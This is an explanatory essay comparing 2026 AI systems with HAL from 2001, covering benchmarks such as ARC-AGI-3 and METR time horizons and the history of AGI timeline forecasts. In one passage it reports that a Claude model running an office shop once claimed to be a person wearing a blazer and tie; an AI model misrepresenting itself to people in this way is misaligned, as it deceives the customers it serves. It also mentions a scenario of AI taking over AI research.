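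Some skills are still found in specialised programs. The 12.8 per cent lipreading result came from a network built for that task, and the strongest chess programs are not language models. A language model can call a chess program, just as it can call a calculator. This seems a fair way to meet the definition, provided the model itself can identify when to use each tool and can discuss the result. HAL also leaves the ship's air and heating to automatic regulators.

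Even a single model has uneven skills. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model set a record of 170 on the mathematical part of the index but scored 164 on software, below the 167 scored by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

### Reasoning in unfamiliar settings

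A test on familiar material cannot separate reasoning from recall, so the ARC Prize Foundation builds puzzles that are unlikely to be in a model's training data. Its third series, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to try the controls, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games, but no leading model scored as much as 1 per cent when the series came out in March 2026.

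ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from that September for two set-ups, which differ in what the model could remember. In the Standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the Provider Adapter set-up, it also keeps its private reasoning from one step to the next, and the software condenses a long history so that the model can continue. "Reasoning effort" is a setting for how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

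| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than in the Standard set-up with maximum effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's figure came from the Standard set-up, where Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large rise. Before Astra came out, OpenAI had argued for the other set-up in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes a game that Sol solved completely once it could keep its reasoning.

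The Standard set-up is fairer for comparing companies, because every model gets the same interface. The adapter seems more appropriate for comparing models with people or with HAL, who don't forget their train of thought after every move.

ARC Prize also counted the moves that about 500 members of the public made in the games, and took the median among those who completed each level. Astra, with the adapter and maximum effort, used fewer moves than this median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to need fewer moves than machines even after machines could finish the games, because a machine might need far more trial and error to discover the rules.

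Astra's notes are also relevant to the dispute over world models. They contained shorthand for the positions of objects, the effects of the controls and the next steps in a plan. In a third set-up, Astra could run code and wrote programs for individual games. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs to find a route, predict the patrols and compare the predictions with what happened. This gives LeCun's critics a very clear example of a system that consults a model before acting, though part of the model was in files that Astra had written. However, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says that they do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

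### Computers and longer jobs

HAL spends most of its time operating equipment. The closest common test for a language model is operating an ordinary computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. On OSWorld, a benchmark for this introduced in 2024, people completed about 72 per cent of the tasks and the best model at the time completed 12 per cent. Astra completed 72.6 per cent of a newer version, OSWorld 2.0, according to OpenAI figures in AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The tasks have changed, so the similar scores do not show that Astra performs as well as people. OpenAI also reported that Astra scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench.

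METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a job a model can manage. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains the method. Skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, while the researchers time them. Models then attempt the same tasks, and the researchers fit a curve to their successes, roughly of the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^k)

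where t is the time a person needs and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. H is the 50 per cent time horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. The 80 per cent horizon is the point where the same curve gives four successes in five. Neither is the length of time that a model can keep running. A model with a horizon of two hours may finish a two-hour task in ten minutes.

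Requiring more reliability shortens the horizon considerably. METR figures quoted in a forum post by tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, give GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent reliability but only 25 minutes at 80 per cent. Six months later Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours at 50 per cent. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the true value could have been from 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long and had often guessed how long people would need for them.

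METR added longer and less clear-cut tasks in November 2026. The full title of its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, though it takes this figure second-hand from The Information. If Astra's success rate falls with task length as GPT-5's did, a 50 per cent success rate on 40-hour tasks would mean an 80 per cent success rate on tasks of about 7 hours.

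The models did worse on work that calls for judgment. METR had them design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) links these weaker results to training, since reinforcement learning is easiest where a program can check the answer. HAL's decisions about the antenna and the mission involve this kind of judgment.

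Results from real workplaces are also lower than METR's horizon would suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 agents at the company (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) completed an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They completed 35 per cent of tasks that would take four to eight hours. These figures put the 50 per cent horizon for this work at roughly two hours, about a twentieth of a working week. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses the gap between benchmark and workplace results as its main evidence that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do, and finds that the gap is growing.

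Part of the gap may come from how each side measures human time. METR's researchers found in 2025 that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a software project's maintainers to fix problems in it. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher two hours might therefore take a newcomer a day or more. But HAL's crew would compare HAL with an experienced colleague, so the lower figures are the better guide here.

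### In charge of a spacecraft

Machines had run spacecraft for limited periods before 2001. Garfinkel noted that onboard computers largely guided the two Voyager probes. In May 1999 NASA went further and gave control of its Deep Space 1 probe to Remote Agent, a symbolic AI program. Engineers gave it goals, and it made its own plans, carried them out and diagnosed faults. During the first run, two parts of the program were stuck waiting for each other, and the engineers had to stop it. In a second run a few days later, it completed the remaining tests, including some with simulated faults. Remote Agent did a small part of HAL's job, though it could not talk about what it was doing.

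In December 2025 engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to plan two drives for the Perseverance rover on Mars. Claude identified hazards in images taken from orbit and chose a series of points for the rover to pass. The engineers checked the commands in a simulation of the rover before sending them. The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres two days later. Because the planning took place on Earth and people approved the result, Claude's role was closer to a route planner's than to HAL's.

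### What remains unshown or disputed

HAL works continuously for months, which is different from finishing one long task. It has to remember what the crew said weeks earlier and stick to its purpose as circumstances change. In 2025 Anthropic had a version of Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month. It found suppliers and dealt with customers, but it sold some goods at a loss and once claimed to be a person wearing a blazer and tie. Later models did better in a second trial. There have been few such trials, and mistakes in running a shop are much less serious than a failure of a spacecraft's air supply.

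*Learning on the job* depends on what counts as learning. Developers normally fix a model's weights before release, so working with someone for a month doesn't change them, though the model can keep notes and reread them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that this falls short of how a new employee improves, by picking up small corrections and habits that nobody writes down. Astra's results with the adapter weaken his argument, because Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar games faster than most people, but each game was short. A model with stored sketches could notice, as HAL does, that Bowman's drawing has improved. It would be harder for a model to use notes to become a better shipmate through experience.

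In the film, HAL boasts that no computer of its series has ever made a mistake. A rough calculation suggests that even a model with a long time horizon can fall far short of that standard. The curve through GPT-5's two horizons reaches 99 per cent success only for tasks that take a person about half a minute. If Astra has a 40-hour horizon and a curve of the same shape, it reaches 99 per cent for tasks of about eight and a half minutes. The true figures may be better, because METR has little data on such short tasks and found that even the models of early 2025 nearly always succeeded at tasks of under four minutes. But a ship's computer would handle thousands of such tasks on one voyage, so even a 1 per cent failure rate would mean many mistakes.

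OpenAI reports that its agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, a job similar to HAL's watch over the ship, but at only 35 per cent of tasks that involved launching one. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that work which appears finished may need substantial correction. In November 2026 the commentator Zvi wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the newest Astra could solve extremely hard problems but had great difficulty working out what its user wanted. That is one writer's judgment, though he found that most users' reactions had been negative.

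HAL's fear is harder to assess, because a language model trained on people's many descriptions of fear can say that it is afraid whether or not it feels anything. Jones and Bergen found that asking about human experiences was among the least effective ways to tell a machine from a person, probably for the same reason. Dennett looked for something more specific than emotional language, and thought HAL differed from Deep Blue because HAL had beliefs about its own beliefs. For example, HAL notices that a problem is new to it and complains that it cannot get rid of a suspicion.

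Researchers can test for a small part of this. In 2025 Jack Lindsey at Anthropic inserted the internal pattern for a concept, such as a particular word, into a model's calculations and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model named the concept about 20 per cent of the time and rarely reported one when none had been inserted. So some models can report on their internal states, though unreliably. But Dennett's condition was for moral responsibility, and a system could meet it without feeling anything. In the film, Bowman says that nobody can truthfully say whether HAL has real feelings, and the same is still true of real machines.

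### Has AGI arrived?

When OpenAI launched Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that people might look back on it as the model with which AGI was created. He said in an interview that he personally thought "we're there". Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Both companies profit from such claims, but there is substantial evidence for them. One model had become very good at advanced mathematics, computer use and unfamiliar games, and older models already passed for people in conversation.

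The AGI Society, which runs a research conference on the subject, observed that neither man had defined AGI and that researchers have no generally accepted test for it. *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser, 2026) notes that the term has also changed its meaning since it left the technical literature. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It called Astra meaningful progress but declined to call it AGI. When it launched the games, it had said that mastering them would not be proof of AGI.

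Other objections concern how well the scores carry over to practice. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports researchers' warnings that Astra's records depended on heavily optimised prompts. This objection is less persuasive for ARC-AGI-3, where the higher score came from letting the model keep its own reasoning. Gary Marcus answered Huang with ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had agreed on in 2024. They would treat success at eight of them as strong evidence of general intelligence. The tasks include following a film the system has not seen before, writing 10,000 lines of code without a bug and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. HAL never makes such a discovery, so a machine could fail Marcus's test and still match HAL.

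The argument resumed in November, when an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, that he had worked out with Claude. Elon Musk said that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun repeated his comparison with teenage learner drivers, since machines still could not drive everywhere a person can, and added that no robot came close to an eight-year-old. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes replies from three users. One said that driverless cars already carry paying passengers, and another that the teenager has had 17 years of training. The third admitted mocking ChatGPT in much the same way in 2024 for failing to count the R's in "strawberry".

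LeCun has a good case against calling these systems equal to people in general, because so much human work involves hands and unfamiliar places. His case is weaker against comparing them with HAL, which has no body apart from the ship. HAL's closest task to driving is steering a space pod, which doesn't involve traffic or pedestrians.

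## How have the estimated dates moved since 1997?

Around HAL's birthday in 1997, a few specialists gave dates, usually because an editor or journalist had asked. Since then, thousands of researchers have answered surveys on the question, and forecasting websites collect new estimates every day. The typical date has come much closer. In the largest surveys, however, nearly all of that change came after mid-2022, and rewording the question shifts the date even more.

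### From Kurzweil's bet to the first polls

Ray Kurzweil has been the most consistent forecaster. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and he still gave that date in 2024. In 2002 he bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, $20,000 on it. The bet's rules are much stricter than those of the experiments that GPT-4.5 passed, because each of three judges will question the machine and three people for two hours apiece. *Timeline of AI timelines*, a list of such predictions, also lists 2023, 2049 and 2059 for Kurzweil, but those are dates by which he expected a given amount of computing power to reach a given price.

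Few of his colleagues were as confident. In July 2006 Dartmouth College marked the fiftieth anniversary of its summer workshop with a conference, AI@50. Bradbury (2006), in *It's a no-brainer*, reported the verdict there that developers still had far to go. Kurzweil told the meeting that machines would pass the Turing test within 25 years. But in an informal poll on when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41 per cent of respondents chose "more than 50 years" and another 41 per cent "never". AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* warns that nobody knows how many people answered, that many were probably students, and that some may have taken "every aspect" to include consciousness. The poll is therefore better evidence of the mood at the conference than of expert opinion.

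People who worked on general intelligence gave earlier dates. *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?* (destinyland, 2010) summarises a poll of 21 experts, seven of whom expected machines to do work worthy of a Nobel Prize within 20 years. Among participants in a January 2011 conference on the impact of AGI, the median estimate for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2050.

Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) was the first widely cited survey to cover several groups at once. In 2012 and 2013 they asked when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave an even chance by 2040 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. Only 170 people answered. Toby Walsh points out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that 72 of them had attended a conference on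 AGI and only 29 came from a list of the hundred most cited AI researchers. Those 29 gave a median of 2050 for an even chance.

Walsh thought that recent successes in deep learning might have brought the date forward, and in early 2017 he surveyed a larger group. The AI researchers gave a median of 2061, while readers of a news article about a poker program, whom he surveyed for comparison, gave 2039. The researchers' date was later than in the earlier survey, probably more because AGI specialists had made up such a large share of the earlier sample than because researchers had changed their minds.

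### One question, four surveys

Tracking how estimates change requires asking similar people the same question each time. Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, have come closest to doing this. In 2016 they wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and 352 people replied. The researchers asked about high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, which they defined as existing "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

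Other respondents, chosen at random, were asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The table gives the year when the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance.

| Survey | People who answered | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
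| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The figures for 2023 come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports 1,714 answers to the HLMI question. The figures for December 2024 come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), because AI Impacts published them only in September 2026. The news report gives 2059 as the 2022 estimate, one year earlier than *Thousands of AI Authors* does.

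The estimated HLMI date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, and another five years earlier a year later. The wait the researchers expected fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years at the end of 2024.

Part of the jump in 2023 could reflect a change in who answered, because the team had expanded its list from two conferences to six publications. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace defends the method on other grounds, saying that the invitation described the topic only vaguely and so did not especially attract people with strong views about danger. The team also paid respondents, sent reminders and looked up the backgrounds of people who had not replied. About 15 per cent of those it contacted in 2023 took part. People with a first degree from Asia replied less often than others and expected HLMI sooner, so a balanced sample would have given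 a somewhat earlier date.

In 2024 the survey's response rate fell to 10 per cent. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers have been publishing less in the venues where the survey finds its names. The answers were also 21 months old when published, so they predate most of the progress that has since persuaded other forecasters.

### What the wording does

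The two columns of dates in the table contradict each other. Every occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation. Full automation of occupations should therefore become feasible no later than HLMI, yet even in the latest survey respondents put it 56 years later. This gap is about three times the total shift in the HLMI date since 2016.

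Portfolio reports that the survey team does not know why the gap is so large. One likely reason is that the occupation question first asked people to think about particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon or a mathematician may be more cautious than someone thinking about machines in general. Whatever the reason, the respondents cannot have had settled dates in mind before they answered.

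The reported date also depends on how analysts combine the answers. Each respondent supplies three points, such as the years in which the chance reaches 10, 50 and 90 per cent. Analysts fit a smooth curve to each respondent's points, average the curves and find the year in which the average reaches 50 per cent. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgment. In an extreme case, if half the respondents were certain of 2035 and the other half of 2095, the average curve would stay at 50 per cent for sixty years, and a few changed answers could move the reported date from one end of that period to the other. Real answers are more spread out, but researchers do disagree by decades.

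HLMI is a poor stand-in for HAL. Zvi notes in *AI Impacts Survey* that "every task" is a very high bar and includes physical work. A HAL-level machine would not have to lay bricks or nurse a patient more cheaply than a person can.

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has separate forecasts for a "weakly general" AI and a more capable "first general" AI. The weaker system has to pass a typed Turing test, solve Winograd sentences, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam and learn an old video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, all as one system. The stronger one has to pass a two-hour Turing test with pictures and sound, pass difficult exams in many subjects, write programs, and assemble a model car from its parts and instructions. In the spring of 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the median forecasts were about 2026 for the weaker system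 and 2032 for the stronger. HAL would have to hold the two-hour conversation but not assemble the car, so its date on this scale would fall between the two.

The forecasts made in 2026 differ even more, partly because forecasters define AGI differently. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies the accuracy of predictions, surveyed a panel in April and May. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, describes the panel's definition of AGI, which is among the most demanding. The blogger Scott Alexander gives his own dates in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) reports the forecast of the head of Google DeepMind. In October the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai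 mare risc al AI* (2026).

| Forecaster | What AGI has to do | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103 researchers | A wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person, including unfamiliar ones | 22% say it exists, another 24% within two years | Playtech |
| Demis Hassabis | Everything human cognition can do | 2028 or 2029 | The Free Press Journal |
| Scott Alexander | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 (even chance) | Astral Codex Ten |
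| Expert panel | 90% of non-physical work better than a professional in the top tenth, at no more than five times the cost | 2050 (median) | Lee |

Definitions do not explain all of the difference in dates, since Hassabis sets a higher standard than Alexander but expects a machine to meet it sooner. He has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and checking whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

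An early report of the panel's results appeared to put the experts' estimate of the chance of a rapid-progress scenario by 2030 at 23 per cent. The organisers had actually asked what share of the panel would later choose that scenario as the best description of events. An expert could expect 23 per cent of colleagues to choose it and still think the scenario very unlikely. The organisers corrected the wording after readers complained, according to the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

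### Which events changed people's minds

AlexNet's victory in 2012 changed what researchers worked on but had little visible effect on the surveys. The same is true of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Go players had not expected a machine to win so soon. In 2014, Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs of the time, guessed that it would take about ten years. Yet AI Impacts points out that the estimated HLMI date moved by only about a year between 2016 and 2022, a period that also included GPT-3.

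*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a late-2019 survey by a different team, in which machine learning researchers gave an even chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. Those who had also taken part in the 2016 survey had, as a group, moved their date later, from 2062 to 2076, although they expected several nearer milestones sooner than before. The group was so small that the shift could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that AlphaGo had made them more hopeful about machines in general.

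GPT-3 had more effect on professional forecasters. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. She compared the computing needed to train a brain-sized network with the amount somebody could afford, and got a median of about 2050. Two years later she moved it to 2040. One of her reasons was that she now pictured a lower bar, a machine that could automate AI research, so part of the ten-year shift came from a change in what she was forecasting.

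The median forecast on Metaculus for the arrival of the "first general" AI moved from around the middle of the century in early 2022 to about 2040 by the end of that year. Much of this shift came in the spring, when Google and DeepMind presented larger and more versatile models, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November. By early 2025 the median was about 2031.

Most researchers changed their answers after ChatGPT. The estimates from the surveys before and after its release differ by 13 years. GPT-4 also came out between those surveys, so they can't show how much each release contributed. ChatGPT introduced no fundamentally new method, but it let every researcher, including those who had paid little attention to language models, ask a machine their own questions and get sensible answers.

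Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio publicly shortened their estimates in 2023. Hinton said in March that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI to take 20 to 50 years, and that he now thought it might take 20 or less. In May he predicted 5 to 20 years, "but without much confidence". Bengio told the United States Senate in July that he and other leading researchers had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it might take a few years or decades.

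Others had less to revise. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had given roughly even odds of human-level AI by 2028 since at least 2011. Inc. Russia reports that he raised this to 65 per cent in November 2026. Hassabis estimated three to five years early in 2026, and two to three in October. The change is smaller than it looks, because more than half a year had passed between the two estimates. In calendar years, he mainly dropped the later dates.

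### The AI Futures Project changes its mind twice

The AI Futures Project's forecasts show most clearly how the AI agents of 2025 and 2026 affected expected dates. In April 2025 this small group, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. The group moved its dates later over the rest of that year, toward 2030 and beyond, but in 2026 it began moving them earlier again. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the group, gave an even chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The group uses this term for AI so capable that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best researchers and no AI.

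Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought such a system likely in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that machines would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The superhuman researcher is a narrow specialist by HAL's standards, since it does AI research, which HAL does not, and need not be able to run a ship. Machines that could automate all white-collar work would be much closer to HAL's level.

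Their main reason was a report that METR published on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which fits four-fifths of a doubling on a logarithmic scale:

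2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

The group's model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of so large a speed-up by November 2026, even with Kokotajlo's settings. When the group kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate, the median arrival date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. The date moved later when the runs also had to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May, because fewer of the remaining runs were growing so steeply.

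They also tried several simpler methods. Extending the recent improvement in AI systems' judgment about which research to pursue gave July or September 2027. Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that its models handled gave late 2027, and extending what staff reported about their own productivity gave the middle of 2028. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods depend on data from one company and the same few months.

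Anthropic also decided how much outsiders could see. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, which then redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors. One sceptic objected that the report "is missing too much". Cotra, who now works at METR, agreed that the debate needed far more concrete evidence, although she thought that some existing evidence, read naively, implied extreme superintelligence within a year. The estimate also rests on well-specified tests, which favour learned systems.

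Zvi expects machines to improve very fast in 2027 but was more cautious about the date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman researcher that year somewhat below one half, and complains that many people were only then reacting to what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a paper from two months before METR's report, extrapolates from recent trends that by mid-2028 machines would carry out AI research projects that take people months, but it calls this extrapolation tentative.

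### Always twenty years away?

The history of these forecasts suggests that the predicted date moves later as time passes. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested this on a database of 95 predictions. The most common prediction, made in more than a third of cases, was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. Experts contradicted one another, and their forecasts closely resembled those of non-experts and older ones that had already failed.

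Armstrong and Sotala had expected poor results for a theoretical reason. People become good judges when they make many similar judgments and soon learn which were wrong, as weather forecasters do. No human-level machine has been built, so nobody has had that kind of practice in predicting when one will be.

Part of the finding rested on a mistake. AI Impacts' *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* explains that one of the groups in the comparison of experts with non-experts was a nearly random mixture, containing experts who had given no reasons and non-experts who had listened to experts. AI Impacts sorted an edited version of the data into AI researchers, AGI researchers, futurists and others, and thought the groups looked fairly different. In AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, Armstrong replied with his own chart. AGI researchers were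 about as optimistic as futurists, but every group except "others" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead. He warned that the data were very sparse. His reply supports the claim that predictions cluster, but not the claim that expertise makes no difference.

Another weakness of the database is that it consists mostly of dates people chose to publish. In 1973 the British researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists, and *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports that most of them expected human-level machines to take 50 years or more. Armstrong and Sotala counted this survey as a single prediction, although it included about ten times as many people as the known individual forecasts from before 1980 combined. People who think such a machine is 50 years away have little reason to publish a prediction about it. The habit of predicting a date about twenty years away may therefore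 belong largely to people who publish forecasts, while their colleagues who didn't publish were more cautious and, so far, more accurate.

The dates in the best recent surveys are now about as far ahead as those in the failed predictions of the past. Researchers in the AI Impacts surveys gave dates 45 years away in 2016 and 37 or 38 years away in 2022, both well outside the cluster of failed predictions. Their estimates then moved into it, at 24 years in 2023 and 18 in 2024. The 2026 expert panel's estimate, at 24 years, is inside it as well.

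Between 2016 and the end of 2024, the estimated date for HLMI moved 19 years earlier, so the wait shortened by 27 years in a little over eight. If people were saying "twenty years" out of habit, the date would have moved about a year later every year. Kurzweil's 2029 and Legg's 2028 have not moved later either. This is a reason to think that forecasters are responding to evidence, though they may be overreacting to it. A series of correct estimates should also not drift predictably in one direction, and the surveys since 2022 have all moved the same way.

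Forecasts from inside the industry fall outside the cluster at the early end, with dates one to three years away. The people who make them can be held to account sooner than those who predict 2050, but only if they have defined what they expect. The *State of AI Report*, which the investor Nathan Benaich publishes every autumn, ended its list of nine predictions in October 2026 with "AGI 2027". Lee observes that it offers no definition that anyone could use to judge whether the prediction came true.

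### The record on forecasts that have come due

Benaich graded the ten predictions he made in 2025, counting two as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* compares the expert panel's views with Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any single human being by the end of 2025. That prediction also failed on any ordinary reading. In the same article, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, a prediction that has a year left to run.

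Amodei had also said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 per cent of all code within three to six months. Fourteen months later, in May 2026, the share at his own company was a little over 80 per cent. He was right about the direction but badly wrong about the speed. Hinton made a worse mistake in 2016, when he advised hospitals to stop training radiologists because machines would do better within five years. Radiologists are still at work ten years later. Also in 2016, Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017.

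Forecasts of AI test scores, by contrast, have usually been too pessimistic. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict how well AI would do a year later on a set of difficult competition maths problems. They expected a score of 13 per cent, and the best system got 50 per cent. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters, people with outstanding records in such contests, gave 2035 as their median date for an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI experts said 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

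Forecasts have since become more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* checks the answers to a survey that looked one year ahead. The participants predicted benchmark results fairly well, but they expected the leading AI companies to earn only about half of what those companies actually earned.

The expert panel's forecasts may already have proved too slow again. When its members answered in the spring of 2026, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80 per cent success. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The experts expected models to reach eight hours in 2030, and the public expected this in 2037. If Astra finishes week-long tasks half the time, it can probably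 complete tasks of about seven hours with 80 per cent success, about twice the length the experts expected for December.

Mathematics may provide a harder test. In 2025 the panel's median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found wide disagreement behind such medians. On this question, a quarter of the experts gave 81 per cent or more and another quarter gave 30 per cent or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The Riemann proof of November 2026 would fulfil the forecast 14 years early. Inc. Russia reports that the proof came with more than 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer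 can check each step, and that Andrew Sutherland of MIT completed a series of independent technical checks a week later. The Clay institute has not yet recognised the problem as solved.
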